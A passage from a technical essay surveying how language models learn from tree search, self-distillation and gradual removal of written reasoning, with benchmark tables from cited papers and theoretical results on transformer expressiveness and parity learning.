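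A Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, gives Tambde's figures. The model solved 3.1% of the Countdown puzzles before training, 7.7% with a best-of-several method, 8.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 11.3% after learning from tree search. Tambde had first tried school mathematics problems, where search made little difference, and switched to Countdown because trying combinations helps there. In an online discussion of the post, at2005 confirmed that tree search used more computation on each training example. The experiment shows that a small model can learn something from search on a task suited to it, but longer ordinary reinforcement learning might have improved the model as much.

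Zhang and colleagues also compared tree search with simpler training methods. Standard tree search in training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 21.63% to 22.33%, and their improved counting raised it to 24.25%. A method that builds no tree and only encourages the model where it is uncertain reached 23.92%. For Qwen3-4B, the best method without a tree scored 53.83%, and theirs scored 54.00%. So when the model answers alone, simpler ways of encouraging variety provide nearly all the benefit.

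Molfetta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score rose from 24.1% to 36.6% after training only on games. When they repeated the training with moves from a simple rule-based program that does no search, the model still reached 33.9%, so search accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it may mainly have learned to work through a question and give an answer in the required form.

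Stronger models gained less. When Qwen3-8B answered without extended reasoning, it gained 3.1 points after learning from search and 2.7 after learning from the rule-following program. With extended reasoning, it gained 0.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points. Search helped more in the games themselves. On games it hadn't trained on, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of the time before training, 35% after learning from the rule-following program, and 45% after learning from search. These figures don't include the resources used to train the game programs.

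Search did better in all five experiments, but only by about one to three points. In board games, by contrast, search took AlphaGo Zero from random play to a level beyond any human. With language models, most of the improvement comes from the checker, and tree search adds a little if its designers choose the details well.

### The search that remains

AlphaGo Zero's network needs only one forward pass per move, but the language models in the table still write out long chains of thought, even if training lets them avoid exploring several branches. A model trained on the puzzle above might go straight to 7 × 10 instead of trying 7 + 10 first, but it would still write down both multiplications and the subtraction.

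Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a tree search at answer time adds after each kind of training. Even without the search, the models could write out their reasoning and run code.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Qwen2.5-7B with search | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.63% | 27.54% | 51.96% | 59.67% |
| Standard tree search | 22.33% | 27.83% | 53.29% | 62.13% |
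| Tree search with learned counts | 24.25% | 32.79% | 54.00% | 66.50% |

Searching at answer time still helps after the model has been trained on search results, which suggests that the weights have not absorbed most of the search. It adds 5.9 points to Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary training, 5.5 after training on standard search, and 8.5 after training with learned counts, where the answer-time search also uses those counts. Compared with ordinary training and no search, learned counts and answer-time search together add 11.2 points, but only 2.6 of them remain when the model answers without search. For Qwen3-4B, 2.0 of 14.5 points remain. In Hex and Go, too, a better network made the search better.

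Part of the gain from searching at answer time probably comes from voting alone, because this search rewards agreement among final answers and the table compares it only with single attempts. A majority vote using the same number of tokens would be a fairer baseline.

Some researchers train models to search better in writing rather than to search less. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models* (2024) describes a method that inserts the steps of a known solution into a written search as landmarks, then trains the model on the resulting text. The model gets better at Countdown and programming problems, but it still tries out possibilities in its chain of thought every time. In *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (2025), Chen, Lai and colleagues train a second language model whose way of choosing responses is meant to become equivalent, in the limit, to an AlphaZero-like search.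 In theory, that would make a separate tree unnecessary, though the model would still produce its response token by token.

Small models can improve a lot by copying a larger model's written reasoning, without any tree search. DeepSeek trained its small models on solutions written by R1. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 49.46%, up from 29.10% for the Qwen mathematics model it was built from. This gain of 20 points is much larger than any that tree search produced in the table of experiments. This model is far smaller than R1, so it uses less compute per token, but it has learned to reason at length as R1 does.

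*Towards Widening The Distillation Bottleneck for Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that small models find long reasoning hard to learn from and inherit a tendency to overthink. It proposes building the training examples from scratch with Monte Carlo tree search and balancing the length of the reasoning in them. Here, the search helps determine what the small model is trained to write, and a shorter chain of thought saves computation on every later question.

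## Language models that teach themselves over repeated rounds

Most of the experiments with answer checkers gave the model one verdict on each finished solution. On-policy distillation corrects the model at every token. The student model writes its own attempt at a problem, and a teacher model computes, at each point in the attempt, a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called "on-policy" because the student writes the text, so the corrections apply to situations the student actually gets into. Anthony and colleagues did something similar in Hex when they used search to choose moves in positions the student had reached.

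### A correction at every token

For an attempt of m tokens, training reduces

(1/m) Σ D(qₜ, pₜ),

where pₜ stands for the student's probabilities at token t, given the problem and the tokens so far, and qₜ for the teacher's probabilities at the same place. D measures how far apart the two are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q, p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)),

summed over every possible token v. It is zero when the two agree and large when the teacher favours a token that the student considers unlikely.

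Suppose the student is solving the Countdown puzzle with the numbers 3, 4, 7 and 10 and the target 58. It begins "7 + 10", while the teacher has been given the solution, 7 × 10 − 3 × 4. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that only two tokens are plausible at each position.

| Token written | Alternative | Student's probability for the token written | Teacher's probability for it | Divergence |
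|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0.04 |
| + | × | 60% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 4 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The average divergence is 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from the plus sign, so training mainly makes multiplication more likely at that point. The last row shows a weakness of the method. After "7 +", the attempt no longer follows the known solution, so the teacher gets little guidance from that solution about what should come next.

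In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a worked solution, an error message, a summary of how an earlier attempt went, or the record of a search. Two closely studied versions, OPSD and SDPO, both date from January 2026. In OPSD the teacher sees a worked solution, and in SDPO it sees a successful attempt or feedback from running the student's program.

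The extra information serves as the amplification step, since it improves the model's performance without changing its weights. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement on 100 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 30% of them alone and 98% when shown a full solution. Unlike a majority vote, a worked solution gives the model information it lacked, but someone has to produce that solution first.

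In *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the teacher no advantage except extra computation, which is closer to the loop Christiano had in mind. Their models run the same layers four times before choosing each token, but can also choose one after two runs. The model after four runs teaches the model after two, using the same text. Because the two share their weights, training the student also changes the teacher. On three years of AIME problems, the larger model averaged 55.5% after four runs before training, 59.4% after learning from a fixed copy of the teacher, and 62.4% when the teacher changed along with the student. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a single update improves the model at both two and four runs, but it does not cover a long series of updates. If the predictions after two runs ever matched those after four, the divergence between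 them would be zero and learning would stop.

### Two hundred short rounds

If the teacher keeps its original weights, the loop runs for only one round. The student can approach what the original model does when shown the solution, but the training targets never improve. OPSD uses a fixed teacher to keep training stable. In the Meta paper *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead copy the student's new weights into the teacher after every update, so a run of 200 updates contains 200 short rounds.

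Qwen3 models were trained on 14,717 mathematics problems with solutions. Their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, was off for both student and teacher. The tests used 120 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Updates | 8 billion weights, OPSD with fixed teacher | 8 billion weights, refreshed teacher | Tokens per answer, refreshed teacher | 4 billion weights, refreshed teacher |
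|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 3,922 | 17.6% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 22.9% | 5,031 | 23.0% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 32.4% | 7,168 | 30.0% |
| 30 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 11,141 | 54.4% |
| 50 | 28.9% | 64.4% | 18,728 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 30.4% | 64.9% | 19,036 | 56.0% |
| 150 | 29.7% | 65.8% | 19,046 | 55.6% |
| 200 | 28.1% | 64.3% | 19,072 | 49.6% |

OPSD also puts the solution in a different part of the prompt, which exaggerates the difference. In a comparison that changed only the teacher, refreshing it raised the larger model's best score from 48.0% to 65.8% and the smaller one's from 25.3% to 60.0%. Repeating the loop therefore helped, but nearly all the improvement came in the first 50 updates. After that, the larger model stayed level and the smaller one got worse. Adding shorter rewrites of the smaller model's own correct answers to its training prevented the decline.

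Before any training, the larger model scored 62.1% with its thinking mode on, using about 18,100 tokens per answer. The smaller one scored 60.0% in that mode, exactly the best score it later reached with thinking off. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from an ability the models already had in thinking mode and learned to use without it. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, fits this explanation less well. It improved from 56.2% to 62.0% while its answers hardly grew longer, though it too peaked at 100 updates.

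Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested where the gains of the original OPSD come from. Unlike the student, the OPSD teacher sees the solution and has its thinking mode on. The researchers varied these two differences separately for Qwen3-8B, then tested the student with thinking off.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
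|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model scored 19.3%, and ordinary training on the reference solutions reached 50.0%. The student did no better when the teacher was given the right solution than when it was given an irrelevant one, and it did best when the teacher had none. The improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode. Trained students even wrote stray end-of-thinking markers in up to 69.9% of their answers. Across the Qwen3 models, a thinking teacher made the student's answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, so the student had learned to write out the teacher's extra steps, which is the opposite of internalising them.

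Yin and colleagues' teacher had its thinking mode turned off, so it could not have passed that mode on in this way. Their results suggest that the loop built up a similar habit by itself. They took a fixed set of wrong attempts and measured how likely the model was to stop after the wrong answer, and how likely it was to write a word such as "wait" at the points where the attempt contained one.

| Probability | Student before | Teacher before | Student after 200 updates | Teacher after 200 updates |
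|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping after a wrong answer | 92.6% | 90.4% | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| Writing the word that begins a correction | 30.1% | 32.8% | 77.0% | 77.4% |

At the start, the teacher was slightly more likely than the student to continue and reconsider. By the end, it was more likely than the student to stop, and had started to train the student to reconsider less. This may partly explain the plateau, but that is a conjecture based on averages over fixed attempts.

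### Agents that get worse with practice

A language model agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, could in principle keep learning from its own work. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over three cycles. In each cycle, the agent attempted a fresh set of tasks and wrote a summary of each attempt. Then, for 30 updates, the model with the summary in view taught the model without it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed household tasks in a text simulation, in settings unlike those in training. OEL is a method designed for repeated deployment.

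| Method | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| SDPO | 57.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 75.3% |

The two plain methods, OEL and SDPO, each improved the agent once and then left it worse than before it had any training. Across two model sizes and three sets of tasks, OEL ended below its first-cycle score in all six cases and SDPO in five.

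Jin and colleagues suspected that the teacher was losing its ability to use summaries. Training teaches the model to act without a summary but does nothing to preserve the ability to use one, which the next teacher needs. To check this, they gave models from different cycles the same tasks and summaries. With a partial version of their method, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third with a summary, and from 60.4% to 45.6% without one. The summaries therefore gave almost no advantage on these tasks after the first cycle and none after the third. They may have helped the teacher more during training, when they came from the same attempts it was scoring.

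ReSAIL makes two main changes. It trains only on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most, and it adds a penalty when the student's behaviour with a summary drifts from the teacher's. With selection alone, success was high after the first cycle but then collapsed from 61.5% to 37.8%. With the penalty alone, it rose slowly from 49.0% to 53.9%. With the full method, it rose from 57.3% to 67.2%.

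The penalty tests the idea that a declining teacher causes the collapse, and the result partly supports it. A different penalty, which kept the model's behaviour steady when it had no summary, reached 65.9% in the third cycle. This result is within the spread of the measurements, so much of the benefit may come from limiting change of any kind. The spread covers only repeated sampling from the same trained models, and a second training run might differ by more. Three cycles are too few to show whether the improved version would level off later.

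### Doubt trained away

A model that can see the solution doesn't need to hesitate. In Kim and colleagues' test on 100 problems, giving the model the full solution cut the average answer from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and cut words of doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", from about 180 per answer to nine. A student model trained on such answers learns to write as if it already had the solution.

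To measure the damage, they trained the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers. Training on answers written without solutions in view changed its scores only slightly, while training on answers written with solutions in view lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions also lowered that score, by about 40%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

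Kim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the decline without a teacher. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning but penalised ten words that express doubt, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that losing expressions of doubt contributes to the decline. However, rechecking usually follows these words, so the loss of rechecking may be what matters, rather than the loss of the words themselves.

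Kim and colleagues also found that refreshing the teacher made things worse, even when each update moved the teacher only 5% of the way towards the student. A more confident student became a more confident teacher, which made the next student more confident still. Yin and colleagues, however, found that refreshing was essential. Both results would make sense if refreshing strengthens whichever tendency is already growing, as repeated voting does. The model was reconsidering more and more in Yin and colleagues' runs, and less and less in Kim and colleagues'.

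This doesn't explain why the two started in opposite directions. The choice of model can't fully explain it, because Kim and colleagues also saw answers become shorter with Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The two teams measured divergence in opposite directions and placed the solution in different parts of the prompt, but when Yin and colleagues switched these one at a time, their model still reached 60.4% and 56.2%. A symmetric measure of divergence left it at 18.0%, below where it started. The method is evidently sensitive to details whose effects nobody can yet predict.

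### Narrower answers and copied mistakes

SDPO's developers measured its reported programming gains on the same problems they used for training, hiding only half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead divided the problems into two halves and trained on only one. After SDPO, Qwen3-8B passed hidden test cases 18.4 points more often on the training problems but 2.5 points less often on new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on new problems by 3.7 points. Two other models showed the same pattern, and one of them lost 9.9 points on new problems.

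After SDPO, the models also wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than after reinforcement learning. Less variety would limit later rounds, because a model that always writes the same solution gives its teacher nothing new to correct. But the experiment shows only that variety fell while performance on new problems stalled, and memorising the training problems could explain both.

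Kim and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. With 128 training questions or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. The smaller the training set, the worse the model did on unfamiliar tests. Adhinarta and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on one science subject at a time. SDPO and reinforcement learning did about equally well on the subject used for training, but SDPO lowered the average score on the other tasks by 7 to 17 points.

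Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first weight changes with the direction that would raise scores on new problems. For the Qwen3 models, the first changes from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed slightly away from that direction. This is limited evidence about a full training run, because training on the reference solutions also started in the wrong direction but produced the largest gain with thinking off.

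Copied mistakes are the least tested of the suspected causes. Yin and colleagues mention that a student may inherit an outside teacher's errors, but they do not measure this. The risk is plausible because nothing checks the teacher's output before the student learns from it. Even when shown the correct solution, Yin and colleagues' untrained teacher assigned more than 90% probability to ending the answer immediately after a wrong result. Adhinarta and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which such teachers could not reliably distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. How much error builds up from round to round is unknown.

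### How far a loop can climb in theory

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, prove when repeated gains can be guaranteed for a simpler loop, in which a model trains on those of its own answers that a checker accepts. If x is the share of questions it answers correctly now, then after the next round the share is, with high probability, at least about

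F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√x.

Here γ is a small share of unusually hard questions, and A shrinks as the number of training questions grows. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more to learn from and improves it further.

With illustrative values of γ = 0.05 and A = 0.2, the guarantee for a model that starts at 10% rises to 32% after one round, then to 60%, 69% and 71%, where it levels off. Four times as many questions would halve A and raise this ceiling to 84%. A plateau can therefore appear even when the checker is perfect and the model loses no variety, because each round has a limited number of accepted answers. A model that starts below a lower threshold, here about 5%, gets too few answers accepted for the formula to guarantee any progress.

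Training on easier questions first can get a model over that threshold. Suppose it solves 4% of a hard set and 40% of an easier one, and its success rate on the hard set is always at least a tenth of its rate on the easier one. A round on the easier set guarantees 63% there, and so at least 6.3% on the hard set. That is above the threshold, so a round on the hard set then raises the guarantee to about 16%. If the ratio were a twentieth instead of a tenth, the model would still be below the threshold after the easier round. Liu and colleagues accordingly find that a curriculum works best when the steps in difficulty are moderate.

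These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a real model may do better. The theory also assumes that a checker filters every answer. In self-distillation, the teacher can get worse and the student can copy its mistakes, and the checker protects against both.

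## Proofs and small experiments on removing written reasoning

After most of the training described so far, a language model still writes out its reasoning, and after self-distillation it often writes more than before. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, can choose a move in one forward pass. Whether a language model can also answer without written reasoning depends on how much computation fits into one pass and whether training can find weights that perform it.

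### What fits into one forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on every position in the text at once but needs the results of the layer below, so a 12-layer network goes through 12 stages in sequence, however long the question is. Writing adds more stages because the network can read each token it has written back in at the first layer. Writing 100 tokens therefore allows a chain of calculation up to about 100 times as long.

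Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR, NOT and majority, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the main results for a transformer with a fixed number of layers and an input of n tokens.

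| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a computer can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes it more than about n² |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in PTIME, those a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most some power of n |

For a question of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a few words of reasoning add little in theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many sequential problems may need written steps in proportion to the length of the input.

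The table assumes that each number inside the network has about log n bits of precision. With a fixed number of bits, a single pass can do less. The last two rows also assume an idealised form of attention (the operation that combines information from different positions) in which the highest-scoring positions share the weight equally. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME. Most theorists believe it is, and any claim that one pass cannot solve a particular problem in PTIME rests on an unproven belief of this kind.

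If such beliefs are correct, some ordinary problems are out of reach for a transformer that answers without written steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, such as whether any series of trains leads from one town to another. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) covers arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. For any fixed number of layers, there is a problem size at which no transformer of reasonable width can give the answer directly. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to their length.

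These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed input length, a large enough network could store the answer to every question, so they don't establish whether a particular model can multiply nine-digit numbers. They also don't establish whether training will find weights that solve a task, only whether such weights exist. Multiplication, counting and parity, the tasks in the small experiments below, are all in TC⁰, so a single pass is enough in principle and the difficulty is in learning them.

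### A definition of internalisation

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, define the outcome that such training aims for. Let h_θ be a network with weights θ, and let P(h_θ) be a slower procedure that runs this network, perhaps many times, without changing its weights. New weights θ′ internalise the procedure if, for every input x,

h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x),

and the new network takes less time than the procedure. For example, if the procedure writes 25 tokens and the last one is the answer, the new network has to give that answer as its first token, every time.

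Both networks must belong to the same class, such as transformers of the same size and shape, so training a small model to copy a large one, as Hinton and colleagues did, doesn't count. The definition is also strict about how closely the two networks must agree. AlphaGo Zero's network never internalised its search in this sense, because it still plays far worse without search.

A looser version requires only that the slow procedure and the fast network have nearly the same average error on some distribution of inputs. This is closer to what researchers measure in practice, but it is satisfied even if the procedure is wrong on 5% of questions and the network is wrong on a different 5%. It also allows any behaviour on inputs outside the distribution.

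### Deleting the reasoning a few tokens at a time

The most successful method for small models is to remove the written reasoning gradually. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) illustrates this with 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits the problem into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add to 408. The model writes digits in reverse order, starting with the units as people do on paper, so its reasoning is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4".

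The model first learns to write all of this. The developers then delete the first token of the reasoning from the training examples, so that the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer. Once it can do that, they delete the next token. After six deletions no reasoning is left, and the model goes directly from the question to the answer. If z₁ to zₘ are the reasoning tokens, x is the question and y the answer, then training with s tokens deleted reduces

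−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which made early attempts unstable. To stabilise training, Deng and colleagues cleared the optimiser's running record of recent gradients after each deletion, because those gradients came from the old task. They also deleted a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model could start practising the next stage early. Deleting twice as fast, or from the end of the reasoning, gave worse results.

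The table compares this method with training on answers alone and with full written reasoning. The school mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of word problems.

| Task and model | Trained on answers alone | Reasoning gradually deleted | Reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit × 5-digit, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit × 9-digit, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
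| School mathematics, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| School mathematics, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| School mathematics, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Evans and colleagues used multiplication as their example of a task that a small network could not learn to do in one call, even from correct answers. In the second row, training on correct answers alone did fail, solving no problems. But the same network, with 117 million weights, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly when the written reasoning was removed gradually during training, and it answered 11 times as fast as with written reasoning. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, while the deleted reasoning had 246 tokens, so the network can't be doing one written step per layer and must do many of them in parallel.

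With eleven-digit numbers, however, the network could not absorb all the reasoning. When only part of the written reasoning was removed, it still reached over 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as the full written version.

The word problems went less well, even though their reasoning was much shorter, with a median of about 20 tokens, so length was not the main obstacle. Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, and the network was trained on 808,000 examples for each length of number. Word problems call for different procedures, so the network must first work out which one to use. Phi-3 wrote the best reasoning of the three models but kept almost none of its advantage when it had to answer directly.

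### Removing it all at once

System 2 distillation, another method from 2024, skips the gradual stages. It is named after psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A model answers a large set of questions by some slow procedure, and the developers discard everything except the final answers. They then train the same model to give those answers immediately. The developers don't need to know the right answers, because they select answers by consistency. They keep an answer if most of several attempts agree on it, or if it stays the same when they change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

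The method worked for three of the four procedures its developers tried with Llama-2-70B-chat. In one, the model rephrases a question before answering, and the method helped on some reasoning tasks. In another, the model rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant material and biased opinions. In the third, the model judges which of two chatbot replies is better by drawing up criteria, such as relevance and clarity, scoring both replies on each, and merging the scores.

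On the judging task, the original model agreed with people's preferences on writing questions 49.0% of the time, and 63.1% when it used the slow procedure. After training on only the procedure's verdicts, it agreed 70.8% of the time without using the procedure. It also beat the procedure on all seven other kinds of question. Throwing out inconsistent verdicts probably helps explain these gains over the procedure, since it made the training examples better than the procedure's average output.

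The fourth procedure was ordinary chain of thought on school mathematics, and there the method failed, plausibly because the other three mainly help the model notice what matters in a text it already has. In a mathematics problem, each step needs the result of the step before, and the student never saw those results. Gradual deletion shows the student the later results while it learns the earlier ones, which may be why Mistral 7B made some progress on similar problems, though it still did much worse than when it wrote out its reasoning.

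### Counting in one pass

It is hard to see why internalisation succeeds or fails on real mathematics problems, so Tsilivis and colleagues used a much simpler task, a counter that wraps round like a clock. A counter of size 7 starts at 0 and adds each input in turn, going back to 0 whenever it reaches 7. With the inputs 3, 5, 6 and 2, it shows 3, then 1 (because 8 is one more than 7), then 0, then 2. The network sees the inputs and must give the final number.

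| Training | What the network learns to write | Result with 15 to 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | Failed |
| Written steps | 3, 1, 0, 2 | Succeeded |
| Gradual removal | 3, 1, 0, 2, then 1, 0, 2, then 0, 2, then 2 | Often succeeded |

Most of the networks had four layers. Each run used 128 new sequences at each of 50,000 updates, and the possible sequences far outnumbered those in training, so no network could succeed by memorising them. Most runs either clearly worked or clearly failed, so Tsilivis and colleagues counted a run as a success if the network gave the right final number more than 95% of the time, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

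The success rate of gradually removing written reasoning varies widely. In one comparison on counters of size 3, 5 and 7, it worked in about a third of runs when removal started from the beginning of the reasoning, and in none when removal started from the end. A likely reason is that removal from the beginning keeps the hard calculation in the same place, right after the inputs. At each stage the network has to take in one more input there, and it can build on what it already does. Removal from the end moves the hard calculation to a new position at every stage.

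Gradual removal could succeed with a single layer, even though taking 25 steps in a single pass might seem to require about 25. With the total number of weights held roughly constant, wide networks of four layers did better than narrower ones of ten, and networks of 25 layers did worst. This suggests that the network spreads the calculation across the width of a layer instead of doing one step per layer. However, all the networks trained with the same learning rate, and very deep, narrow ones are often harder to train, so the way the calculation is laid out may not fully explain the results.

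The network can finish in so few layers because it doesn't have to follow the steps. It can add up all the inputs at once and take the remainder at the end. For example, 3 + 5 + 6 + 2 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Attention suits this because it averages over many positions in parallel. Adding doesn't work when the order of the inputs matters, as when each input rearranges three objects, but gradual removal succeeded on a task like that too. One shortcut for such tasks is to combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

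Counters with the prime sizes 11 and 13 were harder to internalise than those with sizes 14, 15 and 16, although written steps worked equally well for all of them. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a network split one large remainder into several small ones. For a counter of size 12, the network can work out the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the total is 47, these are 2 and 3, and the only number below 12 that gives both is 11. They prove that a network can count this way with a width proportional to the sum of the divisors it uses, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for size 12 but 11 for size 11, because a prime can't be split.

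This explains sizes 14 and 15, whose parts add up to 9 and 8. It doesn't explain size 16, which is a power of a single prime, so this method can't split it either. By the same measure, 16 should be the hardest of the five. There may be a more compact way to count to 16 that the proof doesn't use, but this is a conjecture.

### What the shortcut costs

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the trained counters on sequences in which large inputs were much more common than in training, and found a weakness that was not visible in the networks' ordinary scores. Networks that wrote out their steps did almost as well as before, but those that had internalised the steps were much less likely to pass. For counters of size 3 and 4, accuracy on these sequences fell further as more of the written reasoning was removed. Adding layers helped with a counter of size 2, but not with sizes 3 and 5.

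This could happen, for example, with a counter of size 7 and 25 inputs. In training, every input from 0 to 6 is equally likely, so the average input is 3 and the average total is 75. About 95% of totals lie between 55 and 95. In the unusual sequences the average input is 4.8, so the average total is 120, and most totals lie between 110 and 130.

| | Written steps | Adding everything up |
|---|---|---|
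| What the network has to calculate | The sum of two numbers from 0 to 6, with 7 taken off if needed | The remainder of a total between 0 and 150 |
| Number of cases to learn | 49 | 151 |
| How often training covers the cases that the unusual test needs | Constantly | A total of 120 or more comes up less than once in 200,000 sequences |

The remainder climbs from 0 to 6 and drops back to 0 at every multiple of 7. A network can learn from examples where the drops come at 56, 63, 70 and so on up to 91, but those examples don't force it to put further drops at 112, 119 and 126. It could be almost perfect on ordinary sequences and still guess on sequences with totals outside that range. With written steps, the size of the total doesn't matter, because the network brings the count back below 7 after every input.

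Tsilivis and colleagues hypothesise much the same explanation, that a shallow network has to take a remainder over many inputs at once and may not learn to do that reliably from ordinary sequences. By the strict definition, these networks have not internalised the counting, because they match the written procedure only where training required it. The blind spots that persisted in KataGo despite its search, and the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues found in models trained on complete records of recursive work, are similar failures.

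Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples with reasoning of every length from the start of training, instead of shortening the reasoning in stages. They added a token to each prompt that gave the required length, so a single network could answer at once or write out all its steps. When it wrote them out, it recovered much of the lost accuracy on unusual sequences, which a network trained in stages did not.

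### How internalisation reaches what direct training cannot

Direct training failed completely on nine-digit multiplication and on counting, although weights that solve them exist. Two groups have proved that gradually removing written reasoning can reach such weights for a related problem, learning a hidden parity. The input is a row of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear in k particular places and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn which places matter. If 9 of 20 bits matter, there are 167,960 possible sets of places.

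Suppose the answer depends only on bits 2, 5 and 7. A network that has found bits 2 and 5 is right whenever bit 7 is 0, which is half the time. A network that has found none of the bits is also right half the time. Gradient training works by making small changes that reduce the error, and finding only some of the bits doesn't reduce it, so training gets no guidance towards the full set. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal version of this, a theorem showing that if the number of examples and updates grows only as a power of d, and the gradients contain small errors, training can end up with an error barely below that of guessing.

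This limit applies to gradient methods, not to computers in general. Ordinary algebra can recover the hidden places from little more than d error-free examples. But if some labels are wrong, no efficient method is known.

The written reasoning for this problem is a running parity. The first token gives bit 2, the second gives the parity of bits 2 and 5, and the third gives the parity of all three bits. The first token always equals bit 2 but equals any other bit only half the time, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify bit 2 as its source. Tsilivis and colleagues then delete the tokens one per stage, starting with the first.

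| Stage | What the network must now give directly | Places it already uses | Place it has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bit 2 | None | 2 |
| 2 | Parity of bits 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | Parity of bits 2, 5 and 7 | 2 and 5 | 7 |

At each stage, the remaining error depends on a single unknown bit, which training can find. For 9 places among 20 bits, training must find the right place among at most 20 candidates nine times, so it considers at most 180 candidates instead of 167,960 possible sets. The proof covers a one-layer network that adds up the bits, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a fixed function that distinguishes odd totals from even ones. With enough examples at each stage, roughly in proportion to d³, the final network is very likely to be right on every possible input.

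That result is better than the counter networks' result. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fixed odd-or-even function, which the designers supplied. The counter networks had to learn their own way of taking remainders, and learned it only for common totals. The proof also simplifies the setup by making attention depend only on position and rounding the weights to whole numbers after every stage, although an experiment with 20 bits worked without rounding.

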